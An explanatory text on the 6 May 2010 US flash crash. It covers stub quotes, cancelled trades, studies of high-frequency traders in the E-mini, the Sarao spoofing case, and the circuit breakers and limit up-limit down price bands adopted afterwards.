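Some exchanges' rules required market makers to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times. A firm that did not want to trade could comply by posting a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Normally, nobody traded at a stub quote because other traders' orders offered much better prices. Once those orders were gone, a stub quote could be the best price available.

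Suppose a share trades at $40 and the only buy orders left are for 200 shares at $39.50, 100 shares at $39.20, and a stub quote at one cent. An investor who sends a market order to sell 500 shares will receive an average of $39.40 each for the first 300 and one cent each for the other 200. The price can fall from $39.20 to one cent without any trades in between.

Stop-loss orders made such sales more likely. Once triggered, a typical stop-loss order becomes a market order, which sells at whatever price is available. An investor who bought at $40 and placed a stop-loss order at $36 could therefore lose more than the roughly 10% they might have expected. The sale can also trigger other investors' stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order with a minimum price prevents a sale for a cent, but the shares may not sell at all.

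Shares in the consulting company Accenture had been trading at nearly $40. At 2:47:47 the best bid was about $30, and seven seconds later it was one cent. Within the same second, some trades took place at one cent and others at more than $30, depending on which order each one met. The last one-cent trade took place at 2:48:01, and the price recovered fully within seconds.

The CFTC and SEC counted 7,416 trades at five cents or less that exchanges later cancelled. Short sales, in which the seller does not yet own the shares, made up 70% of these trades between 2:45 and 2:50 and 90% in the next five minutes. It is hard to see why anyone would bet against a share that already cost a cent. One possible explanation is that dealers handling retail orders sold shares on an exchange first and bought them from the customer immediately afterwards, so the records showed a short sale.

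Market makers had also posted offers to sell at absurdly high prices, and the final report records purchases at up to $100,000 a share. Trades at these high prices began only after 2:44. Heavy selling cannot explain why some buyers paid too much, so these trades are good evidence that orders had disappeared from both sides of the book.

Differences between exchanges also suggest that stub quotes mattered. BATS, which did not renew stub quotes, handled 16.5% of trades between 2:40 and 3:00 but only 5.3% of the trades that exchanges later cancelled. Nasdaq handled 28.8% of trades and 59.3% of the cancelled ones. The CFTC and SEC thought BATS's stub-quote policy might explain its low share of cancelled trades but had not yet tested this.

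### The timing of the worst trades

About 86% of US-listed securities never fell more than 10% below their price at 2:40 p.m. The exchanges cancelled trades in 326 of 7,878 securities, including shares of 12 S&P 500 companies but none of the 30 in the Dow.

ETFs did much worse, making up about a tenth of all securities but 70% of those with cancelled trades. A market maker in an ETF normally values the fund from the prices of the shares the fund holds, and hedges by trading those shares. When their prices are unreliable, the market maker can do neither. Funds that held bonds mostly escaped severe falls, which supports this explanation. But many small investors had also placed stop-loss orders on ETFs, and some large investors used ETFs to sell the whole market quickly. A 2012 study by Madhavan, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that trading in the ETFs that reached stub quotes had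 been split among unusually many venues.

The table shows when the cancelled trades took place. It covers all trades that exchanges cancelled that day, in the preliminary count.

| Time | Cancelled trades | Of these, at five cents or less |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2:40 | 209 | 148 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 91 | 6 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 11,446 | 5,158 |
| 2:50–2:55 | 4,703 | 1,928 |
| 2:55–3:00 | 2,011 | 175 |
| After 3:00 | 2,301 | 1 |

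Fewer than 100 of these trades took place from 2:40 to 2:45, when the E-mini was already falling steeply. More than three-quarters took place in the next ten minutes, and the E-mini was recovering for nearly all of that time. The damage to individual shares therefore did not depend on the index continuing to fall. Market makers had already withdrawn, and stop-loss and other market orders were still arriving.

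The Vanguard Total Stock Market fund, an ETF that tracks almost the whole US stock market, collapsed after the market had begun to recover. During the fall and the first part of the recovery, the fund moved with the market, and buyers' and sellers' prices stayed close together. Just before 2:55 the buy orders vanished, and at 2:55:32 someone sold shares in the fund for 15 cents each, even though the companies it owned were worth more than they had been ten minutes earlier.

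### The recovery and the cancelled trades

Prices returned to normal as firms finished checking their data and started quoting again. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the crash, and most shares were trading near their earlier prices. The Dow had fallen as far as 995 points below the previous day's close, but it ended the day down 348 points, or 3.2%.

The quick rebound suggests that the steepest part of the fall came from a shortage of buyers rather than from news about companies or Greece. If investors had learned something that made shares worth 5% less, prices should have stayed down, as they did after the 1987 crash. Some of the day's earlier losses did last, as one would expect if investors were still worried about Europe.

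That evening the exchanges had to decide which trades to cancel. Their rules let them cancel clearly erroneous trades, and when a single share was affected they usually cancelled those more than 10% to 20% from the normal price. With so many shares involved, they chose a limit of 60% from the last price at or before 2:40. The final report counted over 20,000 trades beyond that limit in more than 300 securities between 2:40 and 3:00, a little more than the preliminary count for those 20 minutes.

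The cancelled trades were a tiny part of the market. The shares involved were worth $212 million at their 2:40 prices, while investors traded more than $56 billion of shares between 2:40 and 3:00.

The 60% limit left many bad trades in place. In the preliminary data, about 102,000 trades were at least 10% below the 2:40 price. About 87,000 of these were less than 60% below it, and the exchanges let nearly all of them stand. Procter & Gamble's shares, for example, fell 36% to $39.37 at 2:47:15. An investor who sold at that price got about $22 a share less than the 2:40 price and had no right to cancel. Less than a minute later, Accenture shares sold for a cent each, but the exchanges cancelled those trades and the sellers got their shares back.

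## What caused the 2010 crash, and did high-frequency traders withdraw?

Kirilenko and colleagues had the most detailed records of who traded in the E-mini during the crash. Their data cover every trade in regular hours from 3 to 6 May 2010, with codes for the buying and selling accounts. This let them track the inventories of more than 15,000 accounts and compare the crash with the three days before it.

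### Sorting the accounts

Traders in the E-mini have no official titles, so Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the accounts by their behaviour. To count as an intermediary, an account had to pass three tests on 3, 4 and 5 May:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on at least one of the days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume.
- The typical gap between its position during the day and its final position averaged no more than 0.5% of its daily volume.

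An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day could end the day holding about 500, as long as its position typically stayed within about 50 contracts of that number.

They called the 16 busiest of these accounts high-frequency traders and the others, about 190 on an average day, market makers. Each high-frequency trader traded about 30 times as often as a market maker. Accounts kept these labels on 6 May however they traded that day. Otherwise, an intermediary that abandoned its usual strategy in the crash might have dropped out of its group, making the group look steadier than it was.

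Accounts that ended a day with a net position of at least 15% of their trading volume counted as fundamental buyers or sellers. Those that traded fewer than 10 contracts counted as small traders, and the rest counted as opportunistic traders, a group that probably included many arbitrageurs.

| Group | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 34.2% | 28.6% |
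| Market makers | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 0.5% | 0.3% |

High-frequency traders' share of trading volume fell on 6 May, but the total more than doubled, so they traded about three-quarters more contracts than on the earlier days.

### Inventories and prices

Kirilenko and colleagues then measured how each group's inventory changed with the price from one second to the next, using the regression

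Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + β₀Δpₜ + β₁Δpₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀Δpₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ

yₜ is the group's combined inventory at second t, Δyₜ is the change in inventory during that second, and Δpₜ is the price change in ticks. A tick is the E-mini's smallest price step, a quarter of an index point. β₀ is the number of contracts the group buys in the same second as a one-tick rise, and the other βs cover the next 20 seconds. δ measures how quickly the group reduces its inventory. It was about −0.005 for both groups, a rate that would halve an inventory in a little over two minutes.

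The table shows the first two βs. The crash figures run from 2:32 p.m., when the Sell Algorithm started, to the five-second pause at 2:45:28.

| Contracts bought per one-tick rise | Same second | One second later |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders, normal trading | 31 | 15 |
| High-frequency traders, crash | 33 | 12 |
| Market makers, normal trading | −15 | −1 |
| Market makers, crash | −1 | 11 |

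When the price dropped by a tick in normal trading, high-frequency traders sold about 31 contracts in the same second and market makers bought about 15. During the crash, high-frequency traders responded to a one-tick drop in nearly the same way, but market makers bought only about one contract, then sold 11 in the next second. They made up for this by buying more than usual several seconds later, so they seem to have delayed their buying more than they reduced it.

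The crash lasted less than 14 minutes by this definition, so the estimates are imprecise. The same-second figure for high-frequency traders could be anywhere from about 19 to 47 contracts. Even the low end is far above the zero expected if they had stopped trading. But the regression explains only about 2% of the variation in their inventory changes, so they could have changed their behaviour in ways it would not detect. There is also some sign that their behaviour changed during the recovery, when they began to sell as the price rose, although a joint test of all the coefficients found no significant difference.

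High-frequency traders sell as prices fall, although a market maker normally buys. One explanation is quote sniping. Suppose a market maker is offering to buy at 1,100 when news lowers the contract's value to 1,099. A faster trader can sell to the market maker at 1,100 before the market maker cancels the order, then buy back at the lower price.

The trades fit this pattern. On 3–5 May, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of all sales to waiting buyers at the best price, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before that price dropped. On 6 May the figures were 26% and 39%. In a summary for an LSE blog, Kirilenko and his co-authors write that high-frequency traders are not simply electronic versions of traditional market makers.

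According to slides on an early version of the study, high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that they traded as they had on the previous days. But traders can make a fall worse without changing their behaviour, because the same sales push the price down further once buy orders have disappeared.

### Trading without absorbing the sale

High-frequency traders' combined inventory never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and market makers' never exceeded 1,500. Between 2:32 and the pause, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Even at those peaks, the two groups of intermediaries could have held only about a sixth of that excess. Opportunistic traders bought most of the rest, but only at much lower prices, and they were probably selling shares in New York at the same time.

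Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders followed their usual pattern and added to the selling. They sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped sharply. Market makers, whose behaviour had changed, kept their contracts until after the pause.

High-frequency traders kept trading the E-mini, but they had never been willing to hold more than a small part of an order for 75,000 contracts. Automated firms did withdraw from many individual shares. The evidence for shares is less exact because it relies partly on what firms told investigators about their decisions, whereas the E-mini records show what each account did.

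A rule requiring firms to keep quoting prices would address their withdrawal from trading shares. It would have helped less in the E-mini, where the busiest firms were already trading heavily but too few traders were willing to hold the contracts for more than a few minutes.

### Was the order large enough?

CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, defended the Sell Algorithm as legitimate hedging. In its reply to the official report, CME Group (2010) pointed out that the order for 75,000 contracts was 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. The program made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

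The program ran for about 20 minutes, so the day's volume is a poor comparison. About 1.6 million contracts traded between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m., according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), CME Group's chairman, and the program's 75,000 contracts equal 4.7% of that.

Hot-potato trading had also inflated that volume. Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, as saying that the order needed buyers willing to hold the contracts for more than a few seconds. The order was large compared with what such buyers were willing to take. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, roughly equal to the 33,944 by which fundamental sellers' sales exceeded fundamental buyers' purchases. Without the program, these sales and purchases might have nearly balanced, although some of the buyers probably bought only because prices had fallen.

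The figure of less than 5% partly reflects the program's rule, which based its sales on the previous minute's volume. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute and 40,000 in the next, the program sells 1,800 in the second minute, which is 9% of the first minute's volume but 4.5% of the second's. Its share of trading fell even as it sold more contracts, because other trading grew faster.

CME Group's point about the recovery is stronger. Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate that the order should have lowered prices by only 0.6% also suggests that it was not enough to cause a crash by itself. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, Waddell & Reed had been making similar trades for decades. But even with few buy orders in the market, prices might not have crashed without Waddell & Reed's order.

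Eric Hunsader of the data company Nanex blamed a different sale. He told Euromoney that one trader had bought 3,000 of the Sell Algorithm's contracts and resold them within 50 milliseconds, using up the buy orders at ten price levels. He believed the sale set off enough price updates to overwhelm the systems that process market data. However, ten price levels would normally have absorbed far more than 3,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the best price alone usually had about 500 waiting. The sale could have had this effect only because the order book was already thin, and the contracts had come from the Sell Algorithm.

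### Broken arbitrage

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue that the crash became so severe because arbitrage between the E-mini and other markets stopped working. Arbitrage normally lets a seller in Chicago draw on buyers in New York. If arbitrageurs stop trading, the seller has to rely on buyers in Chicago.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an article about the study, Yueshen reports that at the widest gap, sellers offered the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers bid for the index fund SPY. He also reports that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were the first to crash. He estimates that the large seller lost $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the order's value, by trading at such poor prices.

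A failure of arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY is unlikely to have started the fall. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that it happened at about 2:44:27, when the E-mini had already been falling steeply for more than two minutes. The failure could have made the last minute of the fall worse, and it could explain why the E-mini recovered more slowly than SPY. But the failure may itself have been a result of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive" in the abstract.

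*The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) suggests that position limits might have stopped arbitrage during the crash. Arbitrageurs had been buying E-minis and selling SPY for several minutes. They can normally close these positions as prices swing back and forth, but on 6 May prices moved in only one direction. Their gains and losses roughly cancelled out, but their positions at each exchange kept growing, and the firms that cleared their trades limited the size of those positions. Many arbitrageurs may have reached their limits just when the price gaps were most attractive. This explanation is a conjecture, since the study had no data on individual firms' limits.

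Aldrich and colleagues also found that information still passed between the two markets after arbitrage had failed. Until the pause, traders on Nasdaq changed their SPY orders within 7 to 8 milliseconds of an E-mini price change, as they had all day. Similarly, on the afternoon of 19 October 1987, share buyers in New York kept reacting to the futures price after arbitrage had stopped. In 2010 the response disappeared after the pause and did not return until about 2:55.

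Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, linked the extreme price moves to the splitting of share trading among many exchanges. This splitting cannot explain the first part of the crash in the same way, because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange.

### Toxic order flow

Another theory is that market makers had good reason to leave even before the Sell Algorithm started. Order flow is toxic to market makers when the people they trade with know more than they do, so that the market makers keep buying just before prices fall and selling just before prices rise. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) argue in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* that toxicity rose in the hours and days before the crash.

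Their measure, called VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume and estimates how much of each block came from active buyers and how much from active sellers:

VPIN = average of |buying volume − selling volume| / block volume

VPIN is the average imbalance between active traders' buying and selling over recent blocks of equal volume. If active traders buy 30,000 contracts and sell 10,000 in a block of 40,000, the difference is half the block, so its imbalance is 0.5. Easley and colleagues reported that by 2:30 p.m. VPIN was at its highest level in the history of the E-mini. If so, it could have warned of the crash.

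Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN and disagreed. Just before the crash, VPIN was about 0.53, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days since January 2008. It reached its record only after the crash.

They also found that VPIN rises with trading volume even if buying and selling are no more unbalanced than usual. The original version of VPIN treated all trades in a minute as purchases if the price rose during that minute, and as sales if it fell. In heavy trading, a block fills in a few minutes, so buying minutes and selling minutes have fewer chances to offset each other.

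The effect is easy to calculate if a coin toss decides whether each minute counts as buying or selling:

| Contracts traded per minute | Minutes to fill a block of 40,000 | Average imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 16 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.38 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 1.00 |

In this example, VPIN increases fivefold even though the labels contain no information about who was buying or selling. When Andersen and Bondarenko grouped trades by volume instead of by the minute, VPIN's link with volume nearly disappeared, and high readings were associated with lower volatility instead of higher.

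Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate. By then they preferred a version from Easley and colleagues' *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012) that classifies trades in bulk, splitting each group between buying and selling according to the size of the price change.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, responded that they had also tested the newer version, and that it gave an even weaker warning. On 49 earlier days, it had risen above its 2:30 p.m. level. A simpler indicator, the VIX divided by its average over the previous month, did better. At 2:00 p.m. it was close to the top 1% of its past values, while the newer VPIN was only around the top 20%.

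Both sides accept that high VPIN readings tend to come before volatile trading, but they disagree about whether this is useful. Volatile periods tend to last, so any measure that rises with current volatility will also predict future volatility. Andersen and Bondarenko found that VPIN did not improve predictions of volatility once they took current volume and volatility into account. Easley and colleagues consider that comparison irrelevant, but it seems the right test for a warning system, because traders can already observe volume and volatility.

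The shrinking order book is direct evidence that buyers were becoming cautious before 2:32. VPIN does not establish that they feared better-informed traders, and general worry about Greece would have had a similar effect.

### Late price reports

Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the ten best buying and selling price levels in the E-mini order book to the millisecond. They compared the day of the crash with 9 August 2011, another day of widespread alarm, when the exchange handled a record number of messages. Trading was about as heavy that day and prices followed a similar path for much of the afternoon, but the market did not crash. Widespread alarm and heavy message traffic were therefore not enough to cause a crash.

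They also found a problem with the price data. At 2:42:45 p.m., some SPY trades made outside the exchanges began to appear late in the public price feed. The delay grew steadily, but the rules required a warning label only on trades reported more than 90 seconds late. For three and a half minutes, the feed mixed current prices with old, higher ones, with nothing to distinguish them. The day had 878 quarter-second intervals in which reported SPY prices differed by more than 50 cents. None of the other 33 days in the sample had more than one such interval.

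A program monitoring this feed might have flagged the data as unreliable and stopped trading. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that buyers may have returned because the confusion ended, rather than because of the five-second pause. By their reading, prices did not clearly start rising until about 15 seconds after the pause, when the late reports also stopped for a few seconds.

The delays began after the E-mini had started to fall steeply, so at most they made the fall worse. It is also unknown how many trading programs used the public feed, and heavy trading could have caused both the delays and the withdrawal. Aldrich and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary. Their main conclusion, which supports the official report, is that an unsettled market and the way the Sell Algorithm traded are enough to explain the crash.

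### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. The US Department of Justice brought criminal charges and the CFTC brought a civil case, accusing him of contributing to the May 2010 crash. *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* (Peterson, 2015) reports that Sarao allegedly made $40 million by spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can trade against them.

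Sarao's program typically placed sell orders for 600 contracts at each of four price levels, starting three levels above the best selling price. The program moved the orders with the market so that they stayed too far from the best price to trade. Other traders, seeing so many contracts for sale, might lower their own prices, which would let Sarao buy cheaply. The CFTC said that on 6 May the orders put $170 million to over $200 million of downward pressure on the price. For a time they made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the order book and nearly equalled all the buy orders combined.

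Aldrich and colleagues tested whether such orders move prices, using data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. They compared the difference between sell and buy orders in one five-second period with the price change in the next. An extra 2,400 sell orders at the levels Sarao used were followed by a price fall of about 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash, roughly 37,000 times as much. When they excluded 6 May, the effect was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

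An expert for the government had found that imbalances far from the best price did affect later prices. An average over 34 days is also weak evidence about a few minutes when buyers were disappearing. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can now rule out that some programs watched those distant orders and left because of them. But the CFTC accused Sarao of manipulating prices on at least twelve days, and only one of those days had a crash.

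In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served (about four months in a British prison) and a year of home detention. The plea established that he had deceived other traders, but not that the deception caused the crash. The government never alleged that he intended to cause such a large disruption.

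CME Group (2015) responded to Sarao's arrest by repeating its view that the futures market had not caused the crash. That view does not depend on whether Sarao's orders mattered, but it is hard to reconcile with the official chronology, in which the steep fall began in the E-mini.

### Simulated crashes

Nobody can rerun 6 May without the Sell Algorithm or without Sarao, but an agent-based model is a partial substitute. It simulates individual traders who each follow a rule, and their trades determine prices. Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues (2012) built one based on the E-mini, and Kirilenko and colleagues cite it to support their method of sorting traders.

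Aldrich and colleagues built a simpler model with two high-frequency traders and one agent that represents everyone else. Each step represents about 10 milliseconds, and the computer picks one of the three to act. When picked, that agent buys, sells or posts a new order at random. A high-frequency trader reacts when the price has moved by at least two ticks over the last two steps. After a fall, it sells to every buyer at the best price and then posts a new buy order one tick lower. The other high-frequency trader can sell to that order, so the two may pass contracts back and forth while the price keeps dropping.

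They ran the model 100 times at each setting, simulating about 17 minutes of trading per run, and counted a crash whenever the price rose or fell 5% within a minute. In a second set of runs, they imitated the Sell Algorithm by raising the probability that an ordinary trade or new order was a sale from 50% to 54%. Participation in the table is the probability that the computer picks the ordinary trader.

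| Participation | Runs with a crash, balanced orders | Runs with a crash, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 30% | 70% | 81% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

In this model, extra selling makes crashes more common, but lower participation has a larger effect. With 80% participation, extra selling adds only two crashes in 100 runs. Reducing participation to 60% adds 45 without extra selling. A large order in the model is dangerous mainly when other traders have already left. This is consistent with both the official report and CME Group's point that prices rose while the program was still selling.

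The model shows that simple rules can produce a crash without bad news or anyone intending it, but not that these rules produced the crash of 6 May. Its high-frequency traders are programmed to sell when prices fall and have no inventory limits, although the real ones never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Participation stays the same throughout each run, so the model cannot explain why buyers left or why they came back. It also produces too many crashes. At 70% participation, it would produce two or three on an ordinary trading day.

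Many other sets of rules could produce a similar price chart. A harder test would be whether a model also matches facts its designers did not build into it, such as how little high-frequency traders' combined holdings changed during the burst of trading just before the pause.

The results of "what if" experiments with a model also depend on its rules. The simulated traders ignore orders far from the best price, so adding Sarao's orders to this model could not trigger any selling. That result would follow from the model's design and would not show whether real programs reacted to such orders.

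## How do circuit breakers interrupt a feedback loop?

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits trading when a price moves too far or too fast. The halts of October 1987 were improvised. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms thought some kind of halt was inevitable in a violent market, and that if exchanges did not plan one, overloaded order systems and jammed telephone lines would stop trading at random.

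The Task Force expected three benefits from planned halts. Firms would have time to settle their debts and check that everyone they traded with was solvent. Exchanges could publish the excess of sell orders, and value investors would have time to respond. Even before a crash, a written rule that trading would stop would make it harder for funds to believe that they could always sell huge amounts quickly, so fewer would adopt strategies that depend on such sales, such as portfolio insurance.

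The Task Force acknowledged that halts can keep investors from selling and disrupt hedging. But the breakdowns of 1987 had kept many investors from selling anyway, without warning.

### What a halt has to change

A trading halt postpones the selling that a price fall has triggered but does not cancel it. A portfolio insurer with $1 billion of shares to sell when trading stops still has to sell them when it resumes, unless the price has risen. The halt therefore weakens the loop only if it brings in buyers.

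In the earlier example, each 1% fall triggers 0.6 units of selling and each unit lowers the price by 2%, so the gain is 1.2. A 2% shock leads to further falls of 2.4% and 2.9%, for a total of 7.3%. If the exchange halts trading there, the automated strategies still have 1.7 units to sell. If enough buyers place orders during the halt to reduce price impact to 1% per unit, the gain drops to 0.6 and the price falls another 4.3% before it settles. If no buyers come, the next round of selling lowers the price by 3.5%, and the rounds keep growing.

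Other circuit breakers act on different parts of the loop. A price band forbids trades below a floor, which limits how far each order can move the price. Some trading pauses start when stop-loss orders are about to trigger one another, so they act directly on triggered selling. Limits on index arbitrage weaken the link between futures and shares.

That link also makes it risky to halt one market alone, as the failure of New York's electronic order system showed in 1987. The Task Force therefore wanted a single agency to coordinate halts in shares, futures and options, and considered the Federal Reserve well qualified to do it. No agency took on that role alone, but a working group of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC recommended common halts in May 1988, and the exchanges adopted them that October.

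### Market-wide halts since 1988

The table shows the main versions of the US rule. Each measures the fall from the previous day's close.

| Approved | Index | Falls that stop trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| July 1996 | Dow | 250 and 400 points | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| January 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
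| April 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | Depends on the time of day; rest of the day at 30% |
| May 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

When a circuit breaker's threshold is a fixed number of points, a smaller percentage fall triggers it as share prices rise. A 250-point fall was 12% of the Dow in 1988 but 4.5% by July 1996. The working group had expected quarterly reviews to keep the thresholds near 12% and 20%, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), but the exchanges did not raise them until 1997.

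The new thresholds were still too low. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point (4.54%) fall in the Dow triggered the first market-wide halt. Soon after trading resumed, the fall reached 550 points, which closed the market half an hour early. The market had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and SEC staff found little sign that buyers had been about to run out. They wanted halts only for falls severe enough to threaten a disorderly shutdown, and a normal close whenever possible. The 1998 rules therefore set the thresholds as percentages, and a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. no longer stopped trading.

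On 6 May 2010 the market fell about 9%, just short of the 10% threshold for halting trading. The SEC (2012) then approved lower thresholds and shorter halts to suit faster electronic markets. Exchanges now recalculate the thresholds every day. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, but only before 3:25 p.m., so that the market can close in the usual way. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

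The SEC made these rules permanent in March 2022, in an order titled *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). According to the order, the trigger is an index instead of something investors trade, such as the E-mini or an index fund, because a brief shortage of buyers could push down the price of a single product and stop the whole market by mistake. An index of 500 shares is less exposed to this risk, but it depends on one company's calculation. The company runs the calculation in three separate places, and the SEC noted the company's plan to add an independent backup.

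The order also requires exchanges to test the system regularly and to report to the SEC within six months of any halt. They must review the rules after any fall of more than 5%, even if trading did not stop.

### Limits on index arbitrage

The New York Stock Exchange also tried to weaken the link between futures and shares. Its Rule 80A, which the SEC approved in April 1988, restricted the orders that index arbitrageurs could send electronically after the Dow moved 50 points. *Another Day, Another Collar* (Overdahl and McMillan, 1997) studies the version introduced in 1990, which restricted arbitrage itself on days of large price moves.

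In its later form, the rule let arbitrageurs sell in a falling market only if they did not push the price down further. If a share had just traded down from $40.10 to $40.00, an arbitrageur had to ask for more than $40.00 and wait for a buyer. The rule restricted purchases in a rising market in the same way.

The rule restricting arbitrageurs' share sales reduced the selling that arbitrage could pass from Chicago to New York. But an arbitrageur who cannot sell shares has little reason to buy futures, so a sale of futures lowers their price more. In the two-market model, the rule lowers the cross gain from futures to shares but raises the futures market's own gain, so it could either weaken or strengthen the loop.

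As with the market-wide halts, rising share prices made the 50-point threshold easier to reach. The restrictions took effect 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, sometimes more than once a day. The exchange changed the threshold to a 2% move in 1999, and the restrictions took effect only once in 2004 and 2005.

The exchange repealed the rule in October 2007. In its filing, published in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2007), the exchange argued that the restrictions had neither reduced nor increased volatility, and that they covered only one of many trading strategies. The SEC had already warned in 1999 that the restrictions might separate the share and futures markets.

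### From single-share pauses to price bands

A market-wide halt could not have prevented the worst trades of May 2010, most of which took place in individual shares and funds while the index was recovering. In June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a pause for single shares. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. The rule at first covered only S&P 500 shares, in a trial lasting until 10 December. According to HousingWire, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said a uniform pause would ensure that all markets stopped together. On 6 May, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares while trading continued on rival markets.

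The pause began only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could stop a share. Limit up-limit down, which the SEC approved in May 2012 and made permanent in April 2019, instead prevents trades outside a moving price band. Computers that collect prices from all exchanges calculate the band as

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. It is held for at least 30 seconds and changes only if the new average differs from it by 1% or more. For shares above $3, the price bands are 5% above and below the reference price in Tier 1, which contains the S&P 500, the Russell 1000 (an index of about 1,000 large companies) and many exchange-traded funds. They are 10% above and below it in Tier 2, which contains nearly everything else. Cheaper shares have wider bands. In the last 25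 minutes of the trading day, the bands double for Tier 1 and for Tier 2 shares below $3.

Suppose a Tier 1 share has a reference price of $25.00, so that its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. An investor sends a market order to sell 5,000 shares when these buy orders are waiting:

| Buy price | Shares wanted |
|---|---|
| $24.90 | 1,000 |
| $24.40 | 1,000 |
| $23.75 | 1,000 |
| $22.00 | 2,000 |

The investor sells 3,000 shares at the first three prices. Without a band, the other 2,000 would sell at $22.00, 12% below the reference price. The band prohibits trades below $23.75. Suppose the exchange offers the remaining shares at that price instead.

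The lowest selling price now equals the bottom of the band, which puts the share into a limit state. Under the LULD Plan, traders have 15 seconds to end it. If buyers take all 2,000 shares at $23.75, or the seller cancels the order, trading continues. Otherwise, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five. According to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, the share then reopens with an auction on that exchange. If a pause is still running in the last ten minutes of the trading day, the exchange goes straight to its closing procedure.

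The share can still reach $22.00 after the auction, but buyers will have had at least five minutes to offer a better price, and the investor can cancel the order in the meantime. Under these rules, nobody could have sold Accenture shares for one cent on 6 May 2010, because the band would have blocked the sale.

The band follows the share's average price over the previous five minutes, so it stops fast falls but not slow ones. A share that falls steadily by 1% a minute stays about 2.5% below that average, inside a 5% band. A share that falls by 3% a minute reaches the edge of the band in less than two minutes. A slow fall across the whole market can still trigger a market-wide halt, because the thresholds for that halt are measured from the previous day's close.

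In 2025, shares and funds entered a limit state 97,195 times, according to the *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Operating Committee, which represents the exchanges. There were 10,763 pauses, or about one for every nine limit states. Most limit states therefore ended within 15 seconds, but the count does not show how often this was because buyers arrived or because sellers cancelled their orders. About 65% of the pauses were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more, a group that made up 41% of all securities.

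The automatic rule also has a gap. If the highest bid is below the band but the lowest offer is still inside it, buyers and sellers cannot trade, yet no limit state begins. The LULD Operating Committee calls this a straddle state and counted more than a million of them in 2025. The main exchange may pause trading in such a share but does not have to.

### Stub quotes, cancelled trades and broker checks

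One of three other rules that followed the 2010 crash banned stub quotes. The SEC approved the ban in November 2010, and it took effect the next month. For most of the trading day, market makers in large companies' shares had to quote within 8% of the best price, so if the best bid was $40, they had to bid at least $36.80. The limit was 30% for smaller companies' shares that the single-share pause didn't cover.

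The ban on absurdly priced "stub" quotes adds little market depth. A market maker can comply by offering to buy just 100 shares, and the lowest price it may bid falls along with the best bid. A large sale can therefore still push the price down a long way.

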